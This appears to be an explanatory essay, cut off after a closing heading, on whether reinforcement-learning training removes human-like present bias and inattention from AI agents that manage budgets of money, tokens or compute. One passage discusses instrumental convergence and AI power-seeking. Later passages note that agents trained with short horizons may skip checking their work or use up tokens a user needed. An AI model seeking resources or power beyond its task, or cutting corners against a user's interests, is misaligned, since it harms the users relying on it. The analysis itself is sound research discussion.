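# Does training remove human-like undersaving from AI agents?

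## Undersaving, and what it would mean for an AI agent

Undersaving means keeping less in reserve than one's own long-run objective requires. Economists mostly use the word for households that reach retirement, or a period without work, with less money than they had meant to save. AI agents could also undersave, since they pursue a goal over many steps and have some kind of budget to spend along the way. Most of these agents are now built on large language models.

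An AI agent that cannot see far ahead may save too much or too little. It might build up reserves as a precaution, because it does not know what it will need, and money and other resources serve almost any need. But people cannot see far ahead either, and they often save too little. The usual explanations are present bias, an extra weight on the immediate present that makes people abandon their own earlier plans, and inattention, a failure to take account of needs or risks they could have foreseen. Whether the human evidence carries over to AI agents depends on whether these two causes survive training.

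People can save far less than they intend to. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of research on decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times, describes a study of white-collar workers and their retirement plans. Out of every 100 workers, 68 thought their savings rate was too low, and 24 of those 68 planned to raise it within two months. After four months, 3 of the 24 had done so. Economists disagree about how much people undersave. The Center for Retirement Research's *Are Retirees Falling Short?* contrasts an index that puts half of American households at risk with studies of optimal saving in which fewer than a tenth save too little.

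A person can save little without undersaving. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, imagines a saver who faces a high tax on capital. This person would save more if the government cut the tax but is saving the right amount given the tax. A saver with a self-control problem, by contrast, expects to save less than the right amount under any tax regime. Likewise, an AI agent that uses its whole computing budget because its operator takes away whatever is left is not making a mistake.

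### How agents weigh the future

A discount function gives the weight that an agent attaches to a reward according to its delay. In the standard model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, the agent multiplies the utility of each future period by such a weight and adds up the results. The weight shrinks by the same proportion with every further period of delay:

D(t) = δᵗ

In this formula, called exponential discounting, t is the delay and δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, each extra period of delay reduces a reward's remaining weight by a tenth, whether the wait grows from zero periods to one or from thirty to thirty-one. An exponential discounter's ranking of two dated rewards therefore never changes merely because time has passed. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people follow the formula, and he did not offer it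 as a standard of good choice. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, economists adopted the formula largely for its simplicity.

Experiments on animals and people fit a different curve better. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, and this shape lets an agent change its mind. Take k = 0.25 per day and a choice between 50 units now and 60 units tomorrow. The delayed 60 is worth 60/1.25, or 48, so the agent takes the 50. Now move both rewards thirty days into the future. The 50 is worth 50/8.5, about 5.9, while the 60 is worth 60/8.75, about 6.9, and the agent prefers to wait. When the thirty days are up it will prefer the 50 again. Such a switch is a preference reversal.

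Read and van Leeuwen found a preference reversal in an experiment with snacks. Among participants who chose just after lunch what to receive after lunch a week later, 26% picked something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar. When the experimenters let them choose again on the day, 70% did. The result fits present bias, though Ericson and Laibson caution that it also fits a model in which people have consistent preferences but resisting a temptation within reach takes effort.

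For mathematical work most economists use a simpler approximation, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward at any delay of one period or more has the weight

D(t) = βδᵗ

The parameter β, also between 0 and 1, captures present bias by multiplying the weight of every delayed reward by the same factor, however long the delay. With β = 1 the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Laibson's 1996 calculations use β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 with periods of a year, so the first year of delay removes about 41% of a reward's weight and each later year removes 1% of what remains. Savers with these parameters would give up nine-tenths of a year's income to have the government put the best possible saving incentives in place. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, fitted a model of lifetime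 spending to data on household wealth and credit card debt and estimated stronger present bias, with β = 0.50 and δ = 0.99.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 300 units to consume over three periods, earns no interest, and has logarithmic utility, so that every doubling of consumption in a period adds the same amount of utility. There is no ordinary discounting (δ = 1). Its long-run objective is the plain sum

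U = ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts it consumes. With logarithmic utility the best plan divides the budget in proportion to the weights on the periods. An unbiased agent weights them equally and consumes 100, 100 and 100.

Now suppose the agent weights all later periods by 0.5. In period 1 the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so it consumes 150 and plans to consume 75 in each remaining period. In period 2, which is now the present, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the agent divides the remaining 150 units into 100 and 50. It has broken its own plan even though it has no new information and its circumstances haven't changed.

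| Agent | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Present-biased, as planned in period 1 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Present-biased, as carried out | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Unbiased, but unaware of period 3 until period 2 | 150 | 75 | 75 |

Measured by the long-run objective, the present-biased path is worth the same as an even split of about 273 units, a loss equivalent to 9% of the agent's budget. If the agent consumed 148 in period 1 and passed the extra 2 units through to period 3, giving 148, 100 and 52, the outcome would be better from the standpoint of every period, even with the bias left in the weights. The earlier self therefore does not gain at the expense of the later ones. Self-knowledge does not help much here, because with logarithmic utility an agent that correctly predicts its own lapse in period 2 still consumes 150 in period 1. Commitment,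 meaning some way of binding its later choices, would help.

The last row of the table describes an agent with no present bias. It weights every period equally but fails to notice that there will be a third, so it splits the 300 units evenly between the first two. In period 2 it discovers its error and divides what is left evenly between periods 2 and 3. This agent undersaves through inattention, and an observer who saw only period 1 could not distinguish it from a present-biased agent. The observer could tell them apart in period 2, because the present-biased agent would overspend again.

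Even a full record of spending may not reveal whether a saver is present-biased. Laibson shows that an economist who mistook savers with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 for exponential discounters could fit their steady spending perfectly well with a discount factor of 0.977. Detecting present bias requires comparing plans with actions, or seeing how spending responds when the return on saving changes.

### Inattention and precaution

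The idea that people neglect the future because they picture it badly is older than these formulas. In 1889 the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote of an incomplete picture of future wants, and of "wants that never come to mind at all". Ericson and Laibson describe a modern version, due to Gabaix and Laibson, in which the agent receives only noisy signals about future rewards. Because the agent knows the signals are noisy, it shifts its forecasts towards what it would have guessed without them, and so responds too little to real differences in future rewards. It looks impatient, but its preferences don't conflict with those of its later selves, so it has no reason to want commitment and would benefit instead from better forecasts.

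Precautionary saving, which is holding resources in case of uncertain future needs, has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has 200 units to consume over two periods. If it knows there will be no bills or windfalls, it consumes 100 in each period. If period 2 is equally likely to bring a bill of 50 units or a windfall of 50, its expected wealth is the same, but it does best by consuming about 89 in period 1. It saves about 11 units more because a shortfall would lower its utility more than an equal surplus would raise it.

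People do respond to risk in this way. Carroll and Samwick estimate in *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* that between 39% and 46% of the wealth in a sample of American households exists because some households face more uncertain incomes than others. Households that build up a buffer can still undersave, because the buffer may be too small.

Limited foresight therefore gives an agent a reason to accumulate only if the agent knows it cannot predict its needs. If future needs never occur to the agent, it has no such reason, even though its foresight is just as limited. Which case an AI agent resembles depends on what its training has taught it to notice.

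### What an AI agent can save, and how developers train it

Some AI agents manage money for a user or a business. All of them use compute (the processor time needed to run them) and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), often under a fixed allowance. An agent with a million tokens for a programming job can use nine-tenths of them on a first draft and have too few left to test it. Time before a deadline is a similar resource. An agent can also keep options open, for example by copying a file before changing it or delaying a purchase it cannot undo.

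These resources are a step removed from the consumption in the example. Discounting in the economists' sense applies to utility, and money is only a means to it. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r should discount sums of money at r, however impatient they are for pleasure. An AI agent does not consume in the ordinary sense, so the natural counterpart of utility is progress towards its goal. For an agent that follows instructions, the closest equivalent of a long-run objective is the goal its user has set, although training may have given it tendencies that do not serve that goal.

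Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's billions of numerical settings until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. That text contains sound financial advice and many examples of people failing to provide for the future, and a model that predicts it well can reproduce either.

Developers next train the model on human feedback. People rate its answers or choose the better of two, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. The model learns to be helpful and polite, and it also picks up the raters' preferences in advice about spending and saving.

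Developers then train the model on task outcomes with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when higher reward followed them. For example, the model might try to repair a faulty program and receive a reward if the program then passes its tests. One bounded run of such a task is called an episode, and reward stops counting when the episode ends. Many learning algorithms also use a training discount factor, which shrinks reward for each further step of delay. Unlike in pretraining, spending a budget badly can directly reduce the model's reward.

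### Patience, foresight and a use for resources

Training could change how much an agent saves by changing its patience (how it weighs later rewards against sooner ones), its foresight (how well it anticipates needs), or its goals, which may or may not give it a use for more resources. Training could change one of these without changing the others.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) model patience and foresight separately. They had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, one of them about a shared resource, and fitted a statistical model to the choices. In this model, the value of an action is the immediate change in utility plus δ times the value of the resulting position. A player with a low δ sees later consequences but gives them little weight.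 Another parameter, ω, is the probability that the player looks only one step ahead on a given move, ignoring later consequences. When δ is 0, the player acts the same whether or not it looks further ahead. At other values, a player that sometimes plans to the end and sometimes looks only one step ahead behaves differently from one with a constant, moderate impatience.

Abels and colleagues also found that the models' preferences on standard questionnaires did not consistently predict their behavior in the games. A language model's stated patience is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a budget.

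The remedies differ as well. A better forecast will not make an agent save if it undervalues later periods. An agent that overlooks those periods must first take them into account before greater patience can help.

How much an agent should save also depends on its goals, not just its patience and foresight. An agent with perfect patience and foresight whose task requires 40 units from a budget of 300 will keep those 40 safe for as long as necessary, but it has no reason to accumulate more than 300. If its task ends after the first period, it can spend everything at once without undersaving, because its goal requires no reserve. Spending early may also be the best way to serve a long-run goal, as when a thorough test at the start of a project prevents major repairs at the end.

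Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom proposed that resources, information and open options, among other things, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to seek them, an idea called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests a form of this idea mathematically, treating resources and open options as kinds of power. He represents an agent's choices as a branching tree and assumes that nothing is known about its final goals, so that any ranking of the outcomes is as likely as any reshuffling of it. He concludes that the argument contains some truth but may predict little, because without knowing the agent's goals, one often cannot say which of two options gives it more power. For example, whether an agent should take more money or more time depends on what it is trying to do. On Tarsney's account,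 the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but an assistant with a token allowance is far from that position.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Similarly, an agent might not build a reserve even when one would be useful, either because it never learned to or because hoarding would interfere with its other aims.

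### The case for erasure and the case against

Three arguments suggest that training will remove human-like undersaving. First, if developers reward an agent for long-run outcomes, present bias and inattention lower its reward, so training should weaken them. Second, where agents compete, those that save well should end up with most of the resources, while short-sighted ones run out and drop out of the competition. Third, if human impatience evolved and is tied to hunger and other appetites, an agent without appetites lacks that source of impatience.

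The opposing view is that AI agents become short-sighted too, because their training counts consequences only up to a limited horizon and because developers train them on human text and human judgements.

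## Why rewarding long-run outcomes should penalise present bias and inattention

Present bias and inattention both lower an agent's reward when its developer counts every period in full. How much of either remains after training depends on how much it lowers the reward and, for inattention, on whether the agent can learn to see further ahead.

### How reward reaches an early overspend

Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on language models. A policy is the agent's way of choosing, written as a probability for each action in each situation. After each episode, the developer adjusts the model's settings according to the reward that followed each action. In the notation of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the change after one episode is

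Δθ ∝ Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

θ is the model's numerical settings, and Δθ is the change to them. The policy πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the term beginning with ∇θ is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more likely. The return, Gₜ, is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode and determines how far the settings move. Developers usually subtract a baseline from Gₜ, such as the average return, so that an action with a below-average return becomes less likely.

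Suppose the earlier agent, with 300 units, three periods and logarithmic utility, is rewarded in each period with its utility. In period 1 it consumes either 100 or 150, and it then divides the remainder evenly between periods 2 and 3. Consuming 150 instead of 100 raises the reward in period 1 by 0.41 and lowers the later rewards by 0.58 in total. An agent that weights the future by 0.5 counts that loss as only 0.29, so it consumes 150. The return includes the full 0.58, so it is lower when the agent consumes 150 (13.65) than when it consumes 100 (13.82).

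If the agent tries each option half the time, its average return is about 13.73. Training makes the even split more likely because it returns 0.085 more than this average, and makes the overspend less likely because it returns 0.085 less. The calculation does not use the agent's own weight of 0.5. If the developer had credited each action only with the reward from the same period, the overspend would have scored higher, 5.01 against 4.61, and training would have reinforced overspending.

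The agent must sometimes try the better option, the even split, for training to reinforce it. With two actions, the average push towards the even split is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing it, so the push is about 25 times weaker when p is 0.01 than when p is 0.5. An agent that learned from human text to overspend almost every time will therefore change slowly at first, however much reward it loses by overspending.

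### How much a given bias costs

The table gives the result for agents that apply their bias in every period, with the loss measured against an even split.

| Weight on later periods | Consumption in periods 1, 2, 3 | Utility lost | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150, 100, 50 | 0.288 | 9.1% |
| 0.7 | 125, 103, 72 | 0.076 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 107, 102, 91 | 0.0065 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 103, 101, 96 | 0.0015 | 0.05% |

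If the size of the bias, b, is 1 minus the weight, the loss from a small bias is roughly (7/12)b², so halving the bias cuts the loss to about a quarter. For large biases, the loss grows faster than b². A bias of 0.5 is five times as large as a bias of 0.1 but causes a loss 44 times as large.

Near the best solution, an even split, the loss grows roughly with the square of the amount moved between periods. At the even split, one more unit adds the same utility in every period, so the gain and loss from a small move nearly cancel. Moving 10 units from period 3 to period 1 adds 0.095 to the utility of period 1 and takes 0.105 from period 3, a net loss of 0.010. Moving one unit reduces total utility by about 0.0001, a hundredth as much.

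In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described such behavior as near-rational. People who depart slightly from their best choice lose very little, but their departures can noticeably change the economy. Similarly, with a weight of 0.9 the agent enters period 3 with 91 units instead of 100, a shortfall that is easy to see in its accounts but leaves it barely worse off.

In *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, Cochrane (1989) calculated how much such errors cost consumers in the settings economists use to test theories of saving against national data. Even large errors, such as spending exactly one's current income, cost on the order of one cent to one dollar a quarter. Cochrane proposed treating the range of choices with trivial costs as a margin of error around the theory's predictions. His figures concern responses to changes in income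 and interest rates. Laibson's calculations showed that a lifetime of strong present bias costs far more.

Reinforcement learning updates are noisy because returns vary between episodes for reasons unrelated to saving. One task may be harder than another, or a lucky guess may make up for a bad plan. *SPEED-RL* (2025), a study of how to choose practice problems for reasoning models, measures this noise with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared size of the average update divided by the variance of individual updates. When the ratio approaches zero, a single update brings negligible improvement.

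In the three-period example, raising the weight on the future by 0.01 adds about 0.017 to the return when the weight is 0.5, but only 0.0014 when it is 0.9. The signal is about 12 times weaker at 0.9. The signal-to-noise ratio uses the square of the signal, so it is almost 150 times lower if the noise is the same. A developer could make up for this by averaging across about 150 times as many episodes. This factor is only a rough guide, because the noise changes too. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) finds that the noise-to-signal ratio varies with the policy and changes sharply near the best policies.

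Economists' estimates of β for human present bias, between 0.5 and 0.6, fall in the part of the table with large losses (0.16 to 0.29 in this example). If an agent began with a bias that large, reward for the whole outcome should remove most of it quickly. A β of 0.9 or 0.95 could survive a long training run because correcting it gains so little.

This depends on rewards that fall off smoothly, but many agents receive an all-or-nothing reward, such as a point for a program that passes its tests. Suppose the last stage of a task needs 95 units. An agent with a weight of 0.9 arrives with 91 and fails, while one with a weight of 0.95 arrives with 96 and earns the full reward. *SPEED-RL* notes that the update is zero if all attempts at a task pass or all fail. Training on such a task would therefore push the agent just past the threshold and no further, unless other tasks required a larger reserve.

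### Forecasts that fade with distance

The first section's unbiased agent, which overlooked period 3, earns a return 0.17 below the optimum. Rewarding the whole outcome can correct this agent only by teaching it to expect a third period.

Most inattention is partial. The agent knows that something is coming but has a poor idea of how much it will matter. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that such an agent can look just like a hyperbolic discounter while caring about all periods equally. Suppose a reward at delay t is worth u. The agent imagines the reward and estimates its value as s, which is right on average but noisy. Distant events are harder to picture, so the variance of the noise, wt, grows with the delay. The agent also knows from experience that rewards of this kind are worth μ on average, with variance v.

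The best guess is a weighted average of the fresh estimate s and the usual value μ. The noisier the estimate, the less weight it deserves, and for bell-shaped distributions the correct weight on s is

D(t) = v/(v + wt) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = w/v

Over many such guesses, the noise in s averages out, so the typical estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If μ is zero, this is D(t)u, the true value multiplied by a hyperbolic curve with α in place of k.

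With α = 0.25 per day, the typical agent also switches from the 60 units to the 50, as the earlier hyperbolic discounter did. When the 50 arrives, the agent sees its value clearly, but its estimate of tomorrow's 60 is still slightly imprecise.

Present bias is a mistake by the standard of the long-run objective, so rewarding the whole outcome penalises it. This agent's discounting is different, because relying on μ is the correct response to noisy forecasts. An agent that fully trusted every vivid forecast would keep preparing for needs that never came, and it would earn less reward. Rewarding the whole outcome therefore doesn't discourage the discounting while the forecasts stay as they are, but training can reduce it by improving the forecasts.

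An agent's prior expectations matter as much as the noise in its forecasts. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who spots a distant pothole and can either drive on or swerve, which is as bad as suffering damage of 2. Potholes usually do damage of 1, but this one will do damage of 4. From so far away, the driver's impression should get a weight of only one-tenth, with the rest on the usual damage. The typical estimate is therefore 1.3, and the driver carries on. If the usual damage were 3, the typical estimate would be 3.1 and the driver would swerve. Likewise, an AI agent whose training tasks often ended in expensive repairs could learn to hold a reserve without foreseeing any particular repair.

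The pull towards the usual value can make a reward seem more valuable the further off it is. If future rewards of some kind are usually worth 1 and this one is worth one-half, the estimate rises towards 1 as the reward becomes more distant. Gabaix and Laibson call this anti-discounting. An agent that estimated value this way would set aside too much for a minor need because it was remote.

In the model, better forecasters look more patient, whatever their values. If an agent imagines the future four times and averages the results, the variance of the noise falls to a quarter, and so does α. If α starts at 0.1, the agent's weight on a reward ten periods away rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Gabaix and Laibson point out that people with higher scores on intelligence tests discount less, and that people given an hour to think about how to divide a task over time chose more patiently. Monkeys in an abstract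 computer task behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, but they discounted very little in a task with the same timing that resembled foraging.

Other explanations could account for the correlation with intelligence, but they explain the monkey results less well, since the same animals faced the same delays. If AI agents work in the same way, their apparent patience should vary by domain. An agent with long practice at software projects might keep a sensible reserve of tokens but still plan badly for a household's bills.

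### When looking ahead is costly

So far the agent has had unlimited capacity to think about the future. Gabaix and Laibson also consider an agent with limited capacity, which builds up a picture of each future event from separate details. Suppose an event has ten relevant details, working out each one takes as many steps as there are periods to look ahead, and the agent has 40 steps for each event. It can work out all ten details of an event four periods away, five at eight periods, and two at twenty. Its response to the event's true value is proportional to the number of details it works out, so it falls from 100% at four periods to 50% at eight and 20% at twenty. Beyond four periods the response curve is again a hyperbola.

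If the agent can choose how hard to think, and each step of thinking lowers its reward, it will often do best to think less about distant events. For an AI agent, the reward could be reduced for using tokens or computing time, or for delaying the start of work. In the example, finding out about period 3 raises the agent's reward by 0.17. If the planning needed to find out lowers the reward by 0.2, an agent that doesn't plan will get the highest reward, and further training on the same reward will not change that.

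An agent has even less reason to check for future needs that are rare. Suppose that period 3 follows only one time in ten. An agent that allows for this possibility consumes 143 units in period 1, against 150 for an agent that ignores it, and gains only 0.0024 on average. That gain may not justify even a small effort to check. Checking would be worth more if an unprepared agent failed completely in period 3 instead of getting by on less.

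Whether the result counts as undersaving depends on whose preferences about planning tokens the objective reflects. If the user would also rather save those tokens, the agent is keeping the right amount in reserve, like Laibson's saver under a capital tax. If the developer penalised planning more heavily than the user would, the agent will keep too little by the user's standard.

In *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, Noor and Takeoka (2026) apply the idea of limited capacity to patience. Their agent knows what is coming but must make an effort to care about it. It chooses the weight D(t) it places on utility at each future time t by balancing the future utility this lets it appreciate against a cost that rises with the weight. Its total effort cannot exceed a fixed capacity. Larger future rewards justify more effort, so the agent is more patient when rewards are larger.

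The capacity limit makes different parts of the future compete for the agent's effort. An agent may prefer 300 dollars in period 2 to 100 dollars now. If both options also include 200 dollars in period 1, it may take the 100 now, because some of its effort goes to appreciating the 200. With several worthwhile tasks ahead, such an agent can do one, skip the next opportunity and then resume. More capacity does not always increase saving. An agent that correctly predicts its later choices may save less today if it expects its more patient self tomorrow to leave more money for later than it would like today.

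This second kind of cost carries over less easily to AI agents. Working out a future need takes computation, but the policy-gradient rule doesn't make a large weight on the future require more computation than a small one. Competition for limited planning capacity seems more plausible, and it could make an agent look less patient when it has many pending jobs than when it has one.

### What the argument assumes

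Training can penalise undersaving only if the resulting loss occurs before the episode ends. If the three-period episode stopped after period 2, an agent would earn the highest return by consuming 150 units in each of the first two periods and leaving nothing, so training would reinforce undersaving.

Training must also assign credit to the action responsible for the outcome. This is easy in a three-step problem, but agent runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Many runs produce a single reward at the end, and several common algorithms give every token the same share of it. When a run fails, these algorithms penalise a wrong step at turn 3 only as much as each of the dozens of sound steps after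 it.

Shared credit slows learning but does not necessarily misdirect it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) explains that one lucky or unlucky episode can shift the probabilities of many actions together, and that individual updates may point the right way only on average. Over enough episodes, overspending appears in poor results more often than harmless steps do, and the difference accumulates. A large bias can still be detected, but shared credit makes small biases even harder to detect than they already are.

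Developers can make the training signal more precise. Zhang describes restoring the exact state before a decision, letting the agent continue from the original action and from an alternative, and averaging the difference in reward over many repetitions. Applied to the overspend in period 1, this would isolate the 0.17. The developer must be able to rewind the environment, which many web pages and live systems do not allow. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead proposes estimating each step's value after the outcome is known.

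Finally, the reward has to depend on what the agent keeps in reserve, or at least on the later needs that the reserve would meet. The three-period agent earns utility in every period, so any shortage lowers its return. If a developer rewards a programming agent only for passing tests, a run that uses 950,000 tokens out of a million earns the same reward as one that uses 200,000. The agent learns to save tokens only for problems that arise before the tests run, so it may use up tokens that the user needed for a second job.

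## How training horizons can make agents short-sighted

Training can also teach an agent to undersave, as it would if the three-period episode stopped after period 2. Developers set the training horizon, which is how far ahead consequences affect the training signal, by choosing where an episode ends and sometimes by using a training discount factor below 1. An agent made short-sighted this way would have learned the fault from its training setup rather than inherited it from people, and its mistakes could look quite different from theirs.

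### The training discount factor

With a training discount factor, written γ, the return from step t becomes

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. This is exponential discounting, except that the developer chooses the factor. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), a number known as the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, as much as ten undiscounted steps.

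| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A reward at the effective horizon keeps a little over a third of its weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off. Its length in time depends on what counts as a step. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 days for an agent that acts once a day, but only about a paragraph of text for a language model if each token is a step.

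### Impatience without broken plans

A constant discount factor is a form of exponential discounting, so it makes an agent impatient but never reverses its preference between two rewards as they get closer. With γ = 0.8 per day, an agent takes 50 units now over 60 tomorrow, as the hyperbolic discounter did. When both rewards are thirty days further off, it still prefers the 50, whereas the hyperbolic discounter switched to the 60.

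Steady impatience can cause larger losses than present bias. With γ = 0.5, the agent with 300 units for three periods plans to consume 171, 86 and 43, and it follows this plan. By the undiscounted objective, it loses the equivalent of 14% of its budget, compared with 9% for the present-biased agent with a weight of 0.5. Because the agent already follows its plan, commitment would not help it, and a test that compared its plans with its actions would not detect the problem. To detect it, an observer would have to compare the agent's spending with what the user wants.

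Some planners instead look a fixed number of steps ahead and move this window forward as they go. They revise their plans too, but end up saving more than they had planned. An agent whose window covers two periods consumes 150 units in period 1 and plans to consume the other 150 in period 2. In period 2, its window includes period 3, so it consumes 75 and keeps 75. Neither kind of training horizon reproduces the human pattern of planning to save and then not saving. A single fixed discount factor can't produce a hyperbolic discount curve, but averaging over many possible factors can, as when an agent is unsure how risky it is to wait.

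### Why developers choose short horizons

A developer who cares about the long run may still train with a short horizon. If a task never ends, undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the return finite and, as Bista notes, gives standard planning methods strong guarantees of reaching a solution. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. And when the agent knows little about its environment, a shorter horizon can produce better long-run results.

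Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate from data how their environment responds to each action and then compute the best policy for that estimate. They separated the factor that defines success, γₑ, from the factor γ that the agent plans with. With probability close to 1, the loss from planning with γ is at most

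R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²)√(L/2n)

R is the largest possible reward per step, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and L is a logarithm that grows with the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with a faulty model. If γₑ is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90R and lowers the second term's multiplier from 20,000R to 200R. These are loose, worst-case figures, but they show why the better choice of γ depends on n, since more data shrinks only the second term.

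Having more candidate policies raises the risk of overfitting, which is mistaking accidents of a small sample for real patterns. At γ = 0, only one policy can be best, which is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies become candidates. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies eventually become candidates, and an agent with little data is likely to pick one that looks good only in its sample.

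Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with γₑ = 0.99. For each problem they gave the agent 5, 10, 20 or 50 short records of random behavior, let it plan with factors from 0 to 0.99, and scored the resulting policies in the true environment. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed at roughly 0.65 or lower, an effective horizon of less than three steps. They found the same pattern in a game where a simulated rover collects rocks. The planner had an accurate model of the game but could only sample possible futures. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth rose with the number of samples.

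In the random problems, however, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps. The effects of overspending last until the money is needed. If a reserve matters only late in a task, the first term of the bound could dominate, and a three-step horizon would perform very badly.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit in agents that learn without planning from an explicit model. In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate of how valuable each situation is. After each step it adjusts the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next situation. Amit and colleagues proved that lowering the factor from γₑ to γ gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty of λ times the squared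 estimate, where

λ = (γₑ − γ)/2γ

once the developer rescales the rewards and the size of the adjustments. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero. It acts as a regulariser, a device that stops a learner from reading too much into scarce data.

In experiments on a four-by-four grid with random rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems, a lower discount factor made the estimates more accurate when data were scarce. Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience, with 20 training runs per setting, and scored them on total undiscounted reward. Factors around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, but lower ones generally did better with fewer steps. For a four-legged robot, they give the example of 0.8, which is an effective horizon of five steps.

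Developers can get this benefit without making agents short-sighted. In the grid experiments, an ordinary penalty on the size of the learner's numerical settings worked about as well. Lowering the discount factor also helped less when the data covered some situations much more thinly than others, because the penalty it imposes hardly affects situations the agent seldom visits. These usually include the emergencies that a reserve is for, so a short horizon does little to correct the agent's misjudgements about them, while still reducing the weight it gives to the resulting losses.

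### What language-model agents train on

Most language model training does not discount future rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of design choices, describes a discount factor of γ = 1 as standard. Each answer or task eventually ends, so the return stays finite without discounting. Even a small discount per token would also compound over long runs. In the software-engineering runs of about 131,000 tokens that Zhang's survey describes, a factor of 0.999 per token would leave the first decisions with practically no credit for the outcome.

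During training, agents usually receive a single reward when the interaction ends, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes. Many developers train on this reward with an algorithm called GRPO, which runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the rewards. *Self-Credit* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in a run the same credit. Because a decision at the start counts as much as one at the end, this kind of training doesn't favor early reward within an episode.

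Some training methods do discount later rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a discount between turns, where a turn is one output from the agent and the reply to it. *IterResearch* (2025) trained a research agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.995 per step. If one run finds the right answer in 5 steps and another in 20, the third step earns a credit of 0.99 in the first run and 0.918 in the second. Discounting shortened the average run by 5.7%.

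*GEM* (2025) shows the effect in a guessing game. A small language model had to find a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy, halving the range each time, takes about 5.6 turns. Lower discount factors pushed the model towards that figure. *GEM* also notes that this incentive doesn't work with GRPO, and that developers using GRPO have instead tuned the maximum number of turns.

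When the only reward comes at the end, discounting teaches the agent to use fewer turns rather than to take a smaller, earlier reward, because each extra turn lowers the discounted value of the final reward. According to *ProCredit* (2026), an extra turn at γ = 0.95 lowers the credit of earlier turns by 5% of the value of the rewards still to come. In its three comparisons of runs on the same task, the shortest run had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases.

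An agent that tries to save turns may skip precautions. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success and could spend four more turns checking its work. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the delay multiplies the reward by 0.81, so the check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 98%. At γ = 0.995 the threshold is 81.6%, and at γ = 1 any improvement is enough. A user who cares about reliability and doesn't mind waiting would often want the check when an agent trained at 0.95 would skip it.

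For the majority of agents, which train at γ = 1, the binding limit is the end of the episode.

### Spending before the end

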